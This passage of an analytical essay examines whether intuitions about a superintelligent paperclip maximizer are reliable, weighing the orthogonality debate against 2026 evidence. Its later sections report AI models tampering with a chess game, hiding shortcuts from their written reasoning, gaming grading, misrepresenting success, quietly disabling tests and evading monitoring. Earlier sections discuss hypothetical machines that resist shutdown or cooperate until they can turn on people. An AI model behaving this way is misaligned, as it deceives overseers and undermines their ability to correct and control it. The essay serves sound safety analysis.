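The paperclip maximizer is highly intelligent but has no human motives. Until recently, every highly intelligent mind anyone had dealt with was human. Those minds also got bored, wanted friends and cared what others thought. So we can't learn from experience with clever people whether great intelligence itself gives a mind wider interests, or whether people have both simply because they are human.

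Bostrom uses this point against people who expect a machine to be like us. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different because we are used to comparing human beings only with one another. Their brains were nearly identical, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Bostrom also borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently didn't consider whether a giant insect would be attracted to a human woman.

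These examples are a good reason not to assume that a machine would share our motives, but they give no reason to be confident about what it would do instead. An artist could realize, for instance, that the monster wouldn't want the woman without knowing what it would want.

The machine in the story is also more capable than any example we have. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence could devise plans that would never occur to us, perhaps using undiscovered physics. We might predict that it would seek resources, but not how it would get them.

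Under the definition used here, however, only some questions about the machine are exotic. If it can make paperclips only while it is running, it has a reason to keep running, and people judge means and ends like this every day. But nobody has had practice judging whether a mind that understood everything people understand would go on wanting only paperclips, and no one has yet found a way to split that question into easier ones.

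### Would it see that its goal is pointless?

Some people find it obvious that a superintelligent machine would see that filling the world with paperclips is pointless, while others find it just as obvious that it wouldn't care. The first group may be thinking of people, who often lose interest in a childhood obsession as they learn more about the world. The second may be thinking of existing machines, such as chess programs, which don't tire of chess as they improve. Both groups are extrapolating from something familiar, but the imagined machine is very different from both people and existing machines.

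Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn the first reaction into an argument. They say the usual case for fearing superintelligent AI has two premises: that such AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the two, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

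Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. But a program with only instrumental intelligence, such as one that finds excellent moves in the board game Go, has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason beyond the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of this couldn't also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they call the line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

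They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders well, and general intelligence to the general of an army, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The comparison supports them less than it seems to, because giving up the battle is only a change of means, and the general in the example never asks whether the war is worth winning. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to change its means all the time.

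Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could think about its final goal but would rarely change it. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, it needs a standard for comparing goals. Its standard is the number of paperclips, and it will usually make more of them by keeping its current goal.

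Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximizer and tells it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer changes its goal at once because doing so will result in more paperclips.

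The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't work out that ecosystems really are more valuable than paperclips and change its goal for that reason. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximize paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This answer is hard to fault, but it makes keeping the paperclip goal part of the description of the machine. The feeling that the machine wouldn't care about ecosystems' greater value then adds nothing, because the description already implies it. We still need to know whether any real way of building AI would produce a machine that fits the description, which can't be settled by definition.

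Häggström also denies that the line between thoughts is arbitrary. More intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. To a machine that cares only about Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" would mean that killing them leads to fewer wins. If killing them doesn't change the number of wins, the claim is false, so an intelligent machine wouldn't believe it.

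Müller and Cannon could reply that they mean something that doesn't depend on what the machine cares about. According to moral realism, there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants, and Häggström accepts that this possibility leaves some questions unsettled. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 percent and uses realism to argue against the orthogonality thesis. But to be reassured, we would also need the machine to discover these facts, and knowing them would have to change what it does. If each of those had a 60 percent chance, given that the earlier conditions held, the probability of all three would be 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 31 percent. Many people know that eating meat causes suffering and eat it anyway, so the last requirement isn't trivial even for humans.

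First reactions on either side of this dispute are poor reasons for alarm or reassurance. Whatever the truth is, someone who pictures a brilliant person will probably say that the machine would know better and outgrow paperclips, while someone who pictures a better chess program will probably say that it wouldn't care and would turn us all into paperclips.

This doesn't mean that the chance of disaster is one half, or too small to matter. Müller and Cannon themselves say that they could be wrong, and that the possible loss is large enough to make the risk worth investigating.

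### Anchors and tested concepts

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) proposes using such stories as one of several "anchors", or things to compare future AI systems with. Current machine learning is the obvious anchor, but as models get larger they often gain abilities that nobody designed, so current systems can be a poor guide to later ones. Steinhardt thinks thought experiments sometimes help people anticipate developments that current systems don't yet show.

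A later post in the same series gives the anchors rough weights. Current machine learning gets 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2. Evolution gets 0.5, the economy 0.4, human beings 0.3, corporations and biological systems 0.2 each, and non-human animals 0.1. Thought experiments get about 19 percent of the total weight. Steinhardt would accept giving them twice the weight of current machine learning, but considers a ratio of five to one in either direction indefensible. He intends the weights to vary with the question.

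A low weight gives less protection against a bad intuition than one might expect. Suppose we want the probability that some future system will resist shutdown. Say that current machine learning suggests 5 percent, complex systems 20 percent and a vivid thought experiment 80 percent. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the average is

(4 × 5 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 80) / 9 = 27 percent.

The thought experiment has the smallest weight, but it supplies two-thirds of the total. Without it, the average would be 11 percent. So even if we give a thought experiment little weight, we have to ask whether it justifies a figure as extreme as 80 percent. It might if each step follows from ordinary reasoning about means and ends, but not if the figure comes from our intuitive reaction to the story.

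For distant and unfamiliar subjects, the economist Robin Hanson would instead start with concepts that have already worked on familiar ones, such as those economists use to explain growth and the spread of innovations. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about how advanced AI might arrive, Hanson pointed out that it is very easy to invent new concepts and theories, and that we can find out which ones work only by trying them on things we know a lot about.

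On this approach, we might begin by asking what happens when people hand a task to someone else and reward a measure of success, rather than what a perfect optimizer would do. A factory that pays by the item usually gets more items, and often worse ones. This resembles the way Hawke and Schoonen broke up the story about Paul's wife, since it replaces a question nobody has practice answering with questions people deal with regularly.

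Tested concepts can fail too, if they depend on something that the new case lacks. Piece rates work as well as they do partly because workers get tired, worry about losing their jobs and can't copy themselves. Familiar trends can also mislead when extended too far. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams, in the early twentieth century, studied how fast coal output was doubling and extended the trend to human thought. Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but nobody had tested whether thought grows like coal output.

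Fisher and Severini argue that predictions about whether AI will transform society depend less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about history and technological change. If so, even experts who know exactly how a neural network works may base their forecasts on untested assumptions about history, whether they expect a transformation or confidently doubt one.

### Predictions and results

Some predictions from these stories are now old enough to check. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might do what we told it to instead of what we wanted, and in 2003 Bostrom similarly advised being careful what we wish for. *O problemă tehnologică teoretizată cu decenii în urmă a devenit realitate* ("A technological problem theorized decades ago has become reality"; Jucan, 2026) compares the problem to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

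For example, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win against a chess engine that they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 percent of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36 percent of 123 runs.

In 2014, Stephen Omohundro imagined a computer that tries to maximize its chess performance. Müller and Cannon describe how it comes to pursue more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival, and they ask how a chess program could affect anything beyond the board. The models in the experiment did so quite easily, because they had learned about much more than chess. They could also have explained why fair play is more honourable than cheating. As Häggström would expect, access to that moral thought didn't stop them from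 tampering with the game, although a model told only to win may have taken tampering to be allowed. Still, tampering with a game is a much smaller step than securing an electricity supply.

A second prediction is that a system under pressure to look good will learn to hide what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of making any released model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.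 If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them did, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, since 1.26 × 36.4 is about 46, compared with 11.2 at the start.

This resembles what the stories predicted, but the cause was probably different. A paperclip maximizer hides its plans because it has concluded that people would stop it. In Google's run, training penalized open mentions of shortcuts, so they became less common, which could have happened without the model intending to hide anything. In a comparable run without this direct pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

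The evidence on sabotage fits the stories less well. According to Dragan and Popa, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) reports tests of Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them some incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. *Gram* attributes many of these cases to "overeagerness", which led the models to play a role too enthusiastically or push too hard towards a goal. A machine that single-mindedly pursued a goal should have taken far more of these opportunities for sabotage, unless it recognized the tests or expected to be caught.

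Anthropic has also used a simulated AI company to study covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work instead of refusing or raising a concern. Several other models intervened without permission but said they had done so. Intervening openly without permission is still a fault, but it would be unexpected from a machine that pursues only its assigned task and avoids interference from others.

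Rates are similar in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. These agents understood the rule they broke, whereas people sometimes picture the paperclip disaster as a misunderstanding by a machine without common sense.

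Other expectations have been less accurate. In 2012, Bostrom wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. The strongest systems of 2026 are language models that learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and no programmer gave them a single final goal. They may not share human values, but they can discuss them at length, and their behaviour doesn't look like the pursuit of one simple goal. Bostrom's 2003 argument that a superintelligence would keep its goal dep ­ends on it having a clearly identified top goal, and nobody has found one in today's models.

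Bostrom also thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years". So far, AI has overtaken people at different tasks in different years, with no single moment when it reached the human level. A jump as fast as the one he described could still happen at a later stage.

### How much the successes count

A tally of the successes and failures would be unreliable because nobody drew up a full list of predictions in advance. People remember the ones that came true, and vague ones are easy to count as successes. For example, a warning that machines may do what we say and not what we want could fit almost any failure.

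Intuitions about superintelligence may also have contributed little to the successes. Suppose the paperclip argument implied a 90 percent chance that models would cheat when told to win, and ordinary experience of people paid by results implied an 80 percent chance. Seeing the models cheat would then favour the paperclip argument by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The predictions from the two approaches differ much more on whether a system would try to take over its surroundings, but there is little evidence about that.

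Today's models are good evidence about the imagined machine only when they meet the conditions a prediction depends on. A system can cheat if it is good at finding ways to score well and the score is an imperfect measure of what people want. Today's models meet both conditions, so their cheating is direct evidence, and we can expect the problem to continue unless developers address it. Unlimited expansion requires a stable goal that always benefits from more resources, technology that makes those resources very easy to get, and no rivals able to prevent it. Bostrom says that weaker agents, or agents with equally powerful competitors, may not find expansion worthwhile. Current models' failure to attempt it is therefore only weak evidence against the prediction.

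Good behaviour raises a similar problem. Bostrom points out that a machine might cooperate while that served its goal and turn on people when it no longer did. A patient schemer might therefore pass a test as often as a trustworthy system. Tests are more informative when a schemer would struggle to pass them, for example because it can't tell that it is being tested or because researchers can examine its workings directly. The experiments that gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about their grader were useful for a similar reason.

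### Whether specialists can now learn from experience

In 2003, nobody could test an intuition about how a highly capable AI system would behave. Researchers can now give a model a task, see within hours whether it cheats, and repeat the test thousands of times. For questions about current models, they have something fairly close to the practice and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for skilled intuition. A researcher who has read hundreds of transcripts may well be able to guess which tasks will lead a model to cheat, much as a nurse learns to recognize which infants are ill.

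The feedback is not always reliable, though. *nostalgebraist's shortform* points out that Claude 4 clearly recognized some of its evaluations as tests. Anthropic had checked how common this was in only one kind of evaluation, by counting how often the model spontaneously said that the scenario wasn't real, but a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. A reader's questions on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* raise a further difficulty. Models that suspect a test sometimes behave better and sometimes worse, for instance because they conclude that they are being tested on their skill at deception and should pass. Removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the scenarios also reduced sabotage, so some of the sabotage may have been a reaction to the wording.

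Google's training run shows how feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Someone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have seen talk of shortcuts fall by more than half and concluded that the penalty was working, when it was making the reasoning a worse guide to what the model did. The physician who spread typhoid was similarly misled, because his examinations spread the disease he was checking for. The researchers noticed the problem because they also examined the model's solutions.

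This experience also comes from systems that people can still test, correct and switch off. A specialist may become very good at predicting what next month's model will do and still have no practice with a machine that could prevent all three. Skill at predicting current models would help with such a machine only if each model differed little enough from the last for people to discover their mistakes along the way.

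Specialists could at least find out how far their skill extends by recording predictions, with probabilities, before each new model appears. Steinhardt has given an estimate that others could score in a similar way. If a hypothesis from one of the three main anchors survives an hour of attempts to rule it out, Steinhardt gives it at least a 30 percent chance of eventually getting support from the other two. Someone could collect fifty such hypotheses about AI today and count how many have that support in a few years. If fewer than five do, thought experiments would deserve less weight than Steinhardt gives them, at least for systems like the ones tested.
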